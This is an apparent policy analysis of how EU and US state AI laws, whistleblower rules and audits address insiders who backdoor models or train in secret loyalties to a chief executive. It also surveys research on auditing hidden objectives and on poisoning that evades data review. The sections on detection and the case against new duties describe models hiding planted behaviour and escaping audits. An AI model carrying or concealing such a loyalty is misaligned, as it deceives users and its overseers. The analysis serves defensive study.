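The practical measures offer less protection. Background checks cover people who seek access through their work, but a founder already had access before the company had anyone to check him. Limiting how many people can reach the weights directly does not help if the founder chooses those people. A reviewer may notice odd examples in the training data, but the founder can say they belong to a confidential project and order the reviewer to drop the matter.

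Measure 8.1 is more useful because it concerns who watches whom. It requires signatories to define responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how the company manages it, and giving assurance that the arrangements are adequate. The Code presumes that a signatory has complied if, as appropriate for its risks, it arranges them like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
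| Oversight | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function and outside assurance as appropriate |

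In a company that works this way, the chief executive would have to deceive or win over several people whose job is to ask questions. Measure 8.2 also requires the board and senior management to oversee the resources these people receive, including access to information, so a risk officer who could not see the training records would have grounds to complain.

But the arrangement is only one way to comply. A signatory must allocate the responsibilities "as suitable" for its governance structure, so it can argue for something looser. The table separates people's duties, but the Code does not stop a chief executive from dismissing the risk officer or setting her pay. The Code also does not define a "suitable independent body". Its strict definition of "independent external", which excludes financial and managerial dependence on the signatory, applies to outside evaluators and not to the company's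 own councils.

If the chief executive controls enough votes to replace the directors, the oversight committee depends on him too. If the security team reports to him, he may be able to direct the people who keep the access logs. Splitting up responsibilities still forces him to recruit or deceive more people, any of whom could expose him. But splitting them up cannot make people whose positions depend on him act on what they find.

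The AI Office can at least look for this weakness in advance. Each signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and the office receives the document unredacted. The signatory's Model Report must also explain how its security measures meet the Security Goal. A company that counts its leaders among the threats but gives them control over every safeguard would have to defend that arrangement before any tampering occurred. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a description of "internal governance practices" but do not require anyone to be independent of the chief executive.

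### How likely are leaders to do this?

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks AI company leaders and states as its greatest concerns. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, get around security and monitoring, and use versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests. Their jobs will also be among the last that AI takes over. According to the essay, an attacker will probably have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, so an executive might not need a small team to help.

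Banerjee and Aarne think leaders would be most tempted if their company's models suddenly became far more capable and its governance had not caught up. They cite Theranos, the Volkswagen emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what powerful people do when nobody holds them to account. Those cases show that corporate leaders sometimes organise large deceptions, though none involved an AI model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names an AI company executive, along with hostile states, among those a model might secretly serve.

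The danger may not be so great. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states more likely attackers than insiders, and there is no publicly confirmed case of an executive ordering staff to build a secret loyalty into a model. In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discusses an estimated 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. That figure covers several ways of seizing power, not just coups by company executives.

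The LessWrong essay sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty he wants, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met, the second is the least certain, and the third should hold once AI can automate AI research, probably within a few years. The essay also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad goals a model develops by accident, and that there are only about 25 high-priority beneficiaries to test for, including the heads of AI companies.

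That list is the most promising defence against a chief executive, because his name is an obvious one to test. Some of the essay's other defences would work less well against him. It suggests monitoring what staff ask automated researchers to do, but he may control the monitoring. It also suggests that catching an attacker once makes a second attempt much harder, but this assumes that someone can remove him. Comparing models from rival companies is more robust, because he runs only one of the companies. But the essay warns that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, and then no rival would have a model good enough for the comparison.

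## Would whistleblowers, auditors or inspectors bring it to light?

In the lone-engineer case, a colleague notices the backdoor and tells his manager. In the executive case, a member of the small team would have to report the man who runs the company, and would probably expect to lose their job for it. For situations like this, SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain dangers or breaches, or from using a contract or company policy to prevent the disclosure.

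AGORA's copy of the act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A security engineer who guards the weights fits this description, and so does a researcher who tests models for deception. An engineer who prepares training data usually doesn't, and neither does a salesperson, an accountant or the chief executive's assistant, though any of them might come across evidence of a secret loyalty. Contractors aren't covered because they aren't employees. The colleague in the lone-engineer case could argue that reviewing training data addresses the risk of tampering, but a company that wanted to dismiss him would reply that his job had nothing to do with safety incidents.

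This chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rest of SB 53. Unauthorised modification of weights counts if it causes any damage to property, however small, and the definition extends to foundation models below the frontier threshold. But the chapter uses the term only to define who is a covered employee, so the broader definition protects more people but doesn't expand what they can report. They must still have reasonable cause to believe that what they disclose indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers.

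Some tampering would indicate neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation by the developer. That would be true if the company had followed its framework and the backdoor threatened only one small retailer. Most companies would thank the colleague for finding the sabotage, but one that wanted to hide it from the retailer might not.

Everyone else must rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, which could help a member of the chief executive's team who refused to train the model. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court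 held that the section covers reports of unlawful acts by colleagues as well as by the employer. The colleague would therefore have a good claim to protection if he reasonably believed that the engineer had committed a computer crime.

Section 1102.5 does not protect ordinary staff who report a danger that breaks no law. This gap matters because so much insider tampering falls outside the frontier statutes. Suppose a data engineer finds that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive and reasonably fears a catastrophe, but cannot identify any law that this breaks. A covered employee could report that fear to the Attorney General and be protected, but the data engineer might not be.

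### Reporting the chief executive

A large frontier developer must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

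If the report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. In the executive case, the other directors should therefore learn of the accusation within about three months, but the company would not have to tell the chief executive. This is the most promising route in SB 53 for exposing him, because it informs the people who can dismiss him.

The act removes the duty to tell the accused person about the report but does not forbid telling him, and it does not require the staff who run the channel to be independent of him. If only five people know about the loyalty, he may guess who reported it. The exception also applies only if the employee names him. An employee who finds strange training data but does not know who ordered it would accuse nobody, so the report could go to everyone who normally receives reports, including the chief executive.

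Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. But the law's civil penalties do not cover retaliation, so a fired employee may have to start the case on their own.

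### Whistleblowers outside California

New York's RAISE Act "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts had included some, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law partly fills this gap. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a practice of their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That gives an ordinary engineer in New York a right that SB 53 reserves for covered employees. However, a court might not regard one engineer's secret sabotage as a practice of her employer.

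Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It requires an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, in nearly the same words as SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the channel as going beyond California's approach. Under the official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covered employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency, whereas California's list of protected recipients omits the office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

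Illinois offers less in other ways. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not include property damage from altered weights, even for whistleblowers. It also lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and court orders. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California authorises covered employees to sue over retaliation, while the Illinois and New York acts bar private suits. An employee in Illinois would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 preserves. The clause that exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests also seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to section 30 but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

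The EU protects far more people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff, so it would not matter whether the colleague's job involved safety incidents. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but a whistleblower can go straight to the authorities, and in some circumstances to the public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time. The AI Office opened its own encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

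The directive covers actual and likely breaches of EU law and attempts to conceal them. An employee who discovers a backdoor may not know whether the company has broken Article 55, but needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope.

The greater difficulty is that most of the people who could discover tampering at the company in the test cases probably work in California. If one of them tells the AI Office about a breach of Article 55 and is fired, a European court may be unable to help, because the job and the dismissal were both in California. Section 1102.5 refers to violations of federal, state and local law, so it may not help either unless the same facts also suggest a breach of American law.

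The Code could partly fill this gap. Measure 8.3 lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including not retaliating against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. This example sets no limits by job title or country. But signatories may choose which examples to follow, so it is not a firm promise to employees.

### What outside examiners must look for

Whistleblowers can't report tampering if nobody inside the company notices it, or if everyone who notices is involved. The laws also provide for several kinds of outside check, but none expressly requires the examiner to search a model for hidden behaviour.

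| Check | Who examines | What they examine | Could it expose hidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the EU Code | Independent evaluators appointed by the company | The model, for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Yes, if tests for a listed risk happen to trigger it |
| Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents first, then possibly the model | Yes, if the office decides to look |
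| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the company | Compliance and internal controls | Perhaps indirectly, through missing approvals or records |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated verifiers and registered auditors | Whatever a company chooses to commission | Only if the company asks for such a test |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Internal controls | No public sign that the auditor must test models |

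Under Commitment 3 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, signatories must carry out model evaluations for each systemic risk they have identified. An appendix requires qualified independent evaluators to do so in addition to the company's own staff. The company need not use independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also need not use them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

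The exception for similar models is poorly suited to tampering. A company judges whether two models are similarly safe based on what it knows about them, and in the lone-engineer case it does not know about the backdoor. An updated model trained on poisoned data could therefore go without the outside evaluation that its clean predecessor received.

When evaluators do test a model, they concentrate on the systemic risks. A test for cyber offence measures how well the model can attack computers, and would not ordinarily reveal that it leaves security holes in one customer's code. Tests for loss of control are more likely to reveal tampering, because they may look for deception, and the Code requires evaluations to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers. Such a test might detect a model's hidden loyalty. But an evaluator who finds nothing has fulfilled the task, even if they never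 considered whether the model might serve the chief executive.

SB 53 requires even less. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators took part, but it could truthfully report that none did.

### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Office can appoint independent experts without the company's cooperation, and can require access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

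These powers would be well suited to investigating tampering. Officials could ask for records of who changed the post-training data, compare them with the company's account of its safeguards, and then test the model for loyalty to whoever would be most likely to benefit from the tampering. The chief executive could try to obstruct the investigation, but the company would risk a fine.

The AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has obtained is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It has no duty to inspect each model, and no routine inspection would catch a backdoor that nobody suspected. A credible tip from an employee might give the office reason to suspect one, so the whistleblower rules matter for inspections too.

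A company could fully answer the AI Office's August 2026 requests about security practices without any outsider examining a model. But the answers give the office a written description of each company's safeguards. If an employee later reported that one engineer could change the training data without anyone noticing, officials could compare the report with the company's description.

### Illinois's annual audit

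According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois's SB 315 adds one by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The rest of the act mostly copies its predecessors. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the security clause matches California's wording, including "unreleased model weights", so it is also unclear whether the clause covers training data, and it does not cover system prompts. The developer must describe how it "approaches" security, California's weaker verb. The duty to have a framework begins only on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

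Illinois's reporting and penalty clauses resemble New York's more closely. Developers have the same 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and must send the report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. In Illinois the period starts only when the developer learns facts that point to an incident, not when it determines that one occurred, which removes one excuse for waiting. The maximum penalties match New York's, and Illinois can also fine a developer that skips its audit.

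Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. That would help in the lone-engineer case. If the company had promised that a second person would approve every change to its training data, an auditor could select some changes and ask for the approvals. If these included the engineer's additions and no one had approved them, the auditor would have found a failed control, and someone could examine the data more closely.

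But an auditor who checks a process learns about the model only indirectly. If the framework contained no promise about training data, the auditor would have nothing to compare the company's records with. If the engineer had tricked a reviewer into approving her additions, the records would show nothing wrong. The act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe material deviations, but it does not mention testing the model.

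An auditor might still have to test the model to check some of the developer's claims, such as a claim that users can always control it. The audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But that section excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor could probably examine only the developer's own test results.

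The provision most useful for detecting tampering by an executive requires the auditor to assess in detail the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. A good auditor would ask whether those people can refuse an order from the chief executive, and whether he can see or edit the access logs. From the answers, the auditor might learn that he could tamper with a model unnoticed, even without finding evidence that he had done so.

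The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to soften its criticism. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of the published documents. However, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to spot a pattern across thousands of records.

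The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the Attorney General and the emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may never read about weaknesses in the developer's defences against its own staff.

### Auditors without an audit duty

California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when its governor approved two bills on the subject, but it does not require anyone to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. The act states that it does not require any developer to hire one or to undergo an audit.

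The criteria could still influence what a good audit contains. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a model "in operation". It is free to expect applicants to know how to search for backdoors. A developer might also pay for an audit to help defend against a future lawsuit, because the act makes an audit under an identified standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a case about harm.

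According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the other act creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the act protects whistleblowers at the auditing firms. That protection could matter if a firm found signs of a secret loyalty but its managers wanted to stay quiet to keep a valuable client.

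Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two acts were a first step towards audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". For now, the acts ensure that some auditors will be competent and independent, but a chief executive who has hidden a loyalty in his model can decline to hire them.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories include Meta, which declined to sign the EU Code. The committee could be useful in the executive case if the auditor reported to it directly and the chief executive could not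 choose its members. If the chief executive controls both the committee and the auditor, he can use them to reassure the public.

### Could an examiner find a hidden objective?

A legal duty to search for hidden behaviour would achieve little if the search could not succeed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers that tested whether such a search could work. They trained a model to please the automated scoring systems used in its training, including by exploiting their known flaws, and not to admit that this was its objective. For example, the model had learned that these systems liked recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

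Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without being told the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data, and in some cases used tools that translate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could use the model only through a programming interface, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

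The result suggests access matters a great deal, though four teams and one model are too few to measure the difference. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. An insider hiding a loyalty would try not to leave such obvious evidence.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. An AI investigator, running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's final guesses, of which it could make up to ten, described the planted behaviour.

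With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write varied opening passages, had the suspect model continue them, and gave the investigator the results. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tool. These results are consistent with the Anthropic experiment, because the investigator in *AuditBench* did not have the training data, which a human team might have examined first.

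Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the researchers gave it transcripts from a separate program that tests models in prepared scenarios, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. An auditor who relied on one standard test would therefore miss behaviours that another would catch. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence from a tool did not always help, because the investigator sometimes failed to recognise what was important or to draw the right conclusion.

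Both *AuditBench* and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* report that some models with hidden behaviour escaped detection.

A real audit would be harder in one respect. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so its results do not show how often an investigator would flag a clean model. The investigator had ten guesses and could succeed even if nine were wrong, but in an official audit of a commercial model, those nine would be false accusations. On the other hand, a skilled human team with a stronger AI investigator and several weeks to work might do considerably better than a small model working alone. Banerjee and Aarne treat model auditing as one of four complementary defences, along with secure infrastructure, checks on training data, and monitoring of a model in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

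An examiner's legal right to training data may therefore matter as much as the right to test the model. The AI Office can demand data it needs to assess compliance. Illinois's auditors can ask for training data if it is reasonably necessary to their audit, which is easiest to show when the developer's framework promises to check that data. Under the Code, how much access an external evaluator gets depends on what is appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method.

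None of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep old training data or the logs that record who changed it. In the lone-engineer case, the data may still exist when the colleague becomes suspicious, but an executive could order his staff to delete it before any examiner arrived.

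## What wording would cover insider tampering, and is it needed?

Two earlier bills would have covered some tampering that the present laws miss, although neither named insiders as a threat. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader frontier AI bill, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a broader version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, then replaced it with wording based on SB 53.

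| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe post-training modifications | Implement a protocol describing reasonable protections against unauthorised access and misuse | Follow whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Is an incident reportable before anyone comes to harm? | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | Yes, on nearly the same test | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
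| Size of harm in the main definition | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $10 million | $1 million |

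### SB 1047 and "unsafe" changes

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to adopt reasonable protections against "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" it. "Unauthorized" applies only to access, so an unsafe modification would have been covered no matter who had approved it. This wording would have avoided much of the argument about whether a chief executive can authorise a secret loyalty in his own company's model.

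The bill would also have largely settled whether poisoning data counts as modifying a model. It treated fine-tuning as a post-training modification, and defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", which is how poisoned post-training data changes a model. In the lone-engineer case, the Attorney General could therefore have argued that letting one person add data without review made the company's protections unreasonable, whatever the company had promised. The safety protocol also had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check easily whether the company had followed it, so a promise of "appropriate controls" would not have been enough.

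The wording also had gaps. The bill did not define "unsafe", and it defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities, which a hidden loyalty may not affect. Data poisoned during pre-training would probably have fallen outside the clause. An edit to the system prompt that removed safeguards against hazardous misuse could have qualified, but one that made a chatbot talk about South Africa probably would not. SB 53 is clearer in that its security clause names internal parties.

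In the lone-engineer case, the company might have escaped a civil penalty even if its security was unreasonable, because the bill allowed a penalty only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order better controls. The company would have had to report the backdoor within 72 hours if the discovery revealed a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that increased the risk of a critical harm. That could well apply to a hidden flaw in a power grid's software, but not to one in a small retailer's.

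SB 1047 would also have protected more whistleblowers than SB 53 does. It would have covered any employee who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. A data engineer who discovered a dangerous secret loyalty would have been protected without having to show that her job involved safety incidents.

Newsom cited none of these provisions as a reason for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He thought it could give the public a "false sense of security", and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto therefore shows little about whether California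 would accept a security duty that covered insiders.

A forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called the security clause's reference to "advanced persistent threats" (skilled and well-funded attackers) the bill's single biggest flaw. The post quoted a version that required protections without the word "reasonable", but the final bill included that word. A clause about insiders would face the same difficulty, because no company can guarantee that it will stop every determined member of its core training team.

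### The RAISE Act of June 2025

The June text of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) took most of its definition of a safety incident from SB 1047. The definition included the critical failure of any control, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". The developer had to report such a failure if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

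In the lone-engineer case, the company's controls on training data have plainly failed, so the question under the June wording would have been whether the backdoor increased the risk of a critical harm. One way a model could cause such a harm was by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The current definition lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. A programmer who deliberately hides a security hole in a client's software may well be committing a crime that isn't on that list, so the June wording fits the backdoor better.

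A criminal would still have to exploit the backdoor. Under the June text, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented the harm. A backdoor in a bank's software could probably meet all three conditions because such software is an obvious target. The company would then have had 72 hours to report the colleague's discovery, even though nobody had yet exploited the backdoor.

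The June wording included another kind of safety incident that would have suited the executive case, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". A secretly loyal model does this whenever it serves its principal on its own initiative, even if the chief executive approved. The current law instead counts the behavior only if the model deceives its developer, which leads to the argument about whether a company can be deceived when its leader knows the truth. The June wording still required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a model that only praised the chief executive would not have counted.

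In the prompt-edit case, the company could have argued that irrelevant posts about South Africa are not evidence of a risk to a hundred lives. The Attorney General could have replied that the failed review was the evidence, because an employee who can insert a political message unnoticed can also delete an instruction to refuse help with weapons. That reply is reasonable, but it would make almost any lapse in reviewing prompts reportable, and a court might not have accepted it.

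Lawmakers had already weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier New York State Senate print required annual independent audits and a protocol that outsiders could readily check, and it protected employees who reported a risk of critical harm, but the June text contained none of these provisions.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul then sent back a marked-up copy that replaced the June text with wording almost identical to SB 53. MultiState notes that she had reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused the changes. According to City & State New York (2025), the final agreement made a few changes to strengthen the Californian text.

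Hochul's reason, given in her approval message, was that the June bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "critical failure", which the bill did not define. But the current act does not define "loss of control" or "evading" either, so a wish for precision can't fully explain the change.

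### The third draft of the EU Code

In the EU, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) would have committed signatories to start assessing and mitigating systemic risks while a model was still in development. The engineer in the lone-engineer case adds her data at that stage, so a company that waited until launch to consider such risks would have broken its commitment. This wording would have added little to the adopted Code, which makes checking training data for tampering the default.

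The principles behind the draft are more useful for judging the adopted text. Oliver and colleagues wanted providers to understand clearly how to meet each measure, and wanted the measures to be hard to get round. The adopted check on training data falls short of this because the Code does not specify what to look for or how thoroughly to look. The draft also had no key performance indicators (measurable targets). Its drafters, who were trying to simplify the Code, strengthened the reporting commitments instead. A target for the share of data changes approved by a second person, for example, would have given the AI Office a number to check.

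### Proposals for reform

Banerjee and Aarne's report makes four recommendations, all to the US government, and none would impose a legal duty on developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would write voluntary guidance on protecting models throughout development. Intelligence agencies would test developers' infrastructure and private security companies would try to poison frontier models, both as red-team exercises, which are authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. The other two recommendations are a centre where developers and national security agencies share information about threats, and new federal research programmes.

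Voluntary guidance could gain some legal force, because the state laws require developers' frameworks to address national standards. If NIST recommended a second approval for every change to training data, a company that ignored the recommendation would have to explain its choice or leave a visible gap in its framework. A company that wrote the recommendation into its framework would have to follow it. This would need no new statute, and NIST could revise the guidance as defences improved.

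In a separate essay, Banerjee argues that protecting training data matters most, because direct changes to the weights tend to leave clearer traces. He also warns that an insider with access to the servers could replace an approved model with a poisoned one. To prevent this, he recommends that companies keep signed records of how they trained each model and regularly check the running weights against a reference hash, a short code that changes if the file does. These measures are concrete enough for NIST to recommend or a legislature to require.

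Some proposals would be binding. The senior officer's certificate in New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would revive an idea from California's SB 1047. That bill would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement describing how they had verified compliance. But it set no separate penalty for an officer who signed a false statement, and a chief executive involved in tampering could have signed the statement himself.

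New York could also act without a new law. Hochul's agreement with the legislature included a new office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and that office might use its power over reporting requirements. The New York State Senate's amending text lists information following a critical safety incident as one example of these requirements. A developer might argue that a new category of incident goes beyond that example, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. A federal law like the original FRONTIER Act could still prevent the state from adding such duties.

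The EU can update its Code, but under the third draft, signatories could choose whether to sign each update. If the adopted Code works the same way, a stricter measure on insiders would not automatically bind existing signatories.

### The case against new duties

Few cases of insider tampering at AI developers are publicly known. The best known are the ByteDance intern's sabotage and the two edits to Grok's prompt, and none is known to have physically harmed anyone. Newsom wanted AI rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and three incidents at two companies are little evidence for regulating the daily work of thousands of engineers.

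Developers also have strong reasons to prevent tampering even without a legal duty. A company whose coding model sabotages a bank will lose the bank's business and probably many other customers. If it catches the employee responsible, it can dismiss them, sue for damages and call the police. A new duty would mostly add paperwork and possible fines for a company already harmed by the tampering.

Monitoring staff closely enough to stop a skilled insider would be expensive and unpleasant. Engineers may change datasets and prompts many times a day, and a reviewer with hundreds of requests to approve will soon stop reading them. A serious programme would also look at people's working hours, finances and foreign contacts. Immigrants would probably attract more suspicion than their colleagues, and some good researchers would leave. Monitoring could also expose whistleblowers, because an employee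 collecting evidence against the chief executive may look much like a spy.

Reports of tampering could help attackers. A useful report would explain which control failed and how the insider got past it. An office that held such reports from every large developer would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Companies might also search less thoroughly for backdoors if they had to report every one they found to the government.

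Above all, nobody can reliably find well-hidden tampering. Banerjee describes experiments in which researchers prompted a model to like owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. This works only if both models share a base model, but an insider would have access to the company's own. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and it adopted a Hitler-like persona. A reviewer could inspect either dataset without noticing anything dangerous. If the law required such inspections, companies would pay for checks that the most skilled insiders could defeat, and the public would wrongly feel safer.

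Banerjee also doubts that a backdoor that activates in many situations would stay hidden during testing. One that depends on an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only the few people who use it. If he is right, much tampering will be either easy to find or limited in its effects.

### How supporters could reply

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare, because insiders try to hide it and companies generally don't have to disclose tampering that caused no harm. Banerjee similarly argues that we never hear about the most successful sabotage between states, and that victims dislike publicity. None of this shows that tampering is common. But the uncertainty supports a reporting duty, which would produce the evidence Newsom asked for, more than it supports expensive compulsory controls.

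Criminal and employment laws work best when the company wants to act against the culprit. In the executive case, the culprit is the company's leader. Even in the lone-engineer case, a company worried about its reputation might quietly dismiss the engineer and leave the customer with flawed code. The company has a commercial incentive to prevent tampering, but once tampering has happened, the same incentive gives it a reason to hide it.

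Legislators could reduce the intrusion by requiring developers to record and review changes to models rather than monitor the people who make them. Software companies already keep version histories and have colleagues review one another's code. Developers could extend both practices to post-training data and system prompts without reading anyone's messages. Whistleblowers would still face some risk, because a log of who opened which file can identify a source. A law requiring such logs would need to restrict how employers use them.

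Confidentiality would reduce the danger from reports but not remove it. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and a first report could omit technical details until the company had repaired the model. A company might still search less thoroughly for tampering so that it has nothing to report. This objection is serious, and the best answer is probably to combine reporting with a basic duty to keep records and review changes.

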